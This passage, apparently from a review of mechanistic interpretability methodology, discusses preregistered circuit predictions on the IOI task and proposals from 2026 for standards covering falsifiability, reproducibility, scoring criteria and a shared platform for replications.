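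A circuit researcher could similarly commit to a prediction before examining a new model family. For the IOI task, the researcher might predict that at least one head in the second half of the network lowers the score of the repeated name, and that disabling it reduces the logit difference by at least 10%. A success would still be evidence from only one new family, but the researcher could not have produced it by adjusting the definition afterwards.

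### Proposals for common standards

Several groups proposed standards in 2026. Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and say that many current interpretations fall short. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) includes falsifiable claims in a checklist for authors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers, including the original IOI study, and recommends that authors state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that the conference require statements of scope, but for safety claims about the most advanced models, not for circuits in particular.

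In the most detailed scheme, Barez and colleagues recommend scoring a finding on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. The stability tests repeat the interpretability method with different seeds, different settings and paraphrased prompts. None of the five criteria requires testing a second language model, so a finding could score well on all of them and still hold for only one model.

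Standards for methods matter as much as the number of models. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Testing more models with the same two methods would probably have prolonged the dispute.

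Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can attach replications, failures and partial results to a published claim at any time. They would let guidelines develop from what proves useful there, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform would need enough people to contribute, and they may not. But it would let researchers report results too small for a paper, for example that a circuit was missing from the fifth model family they tried.
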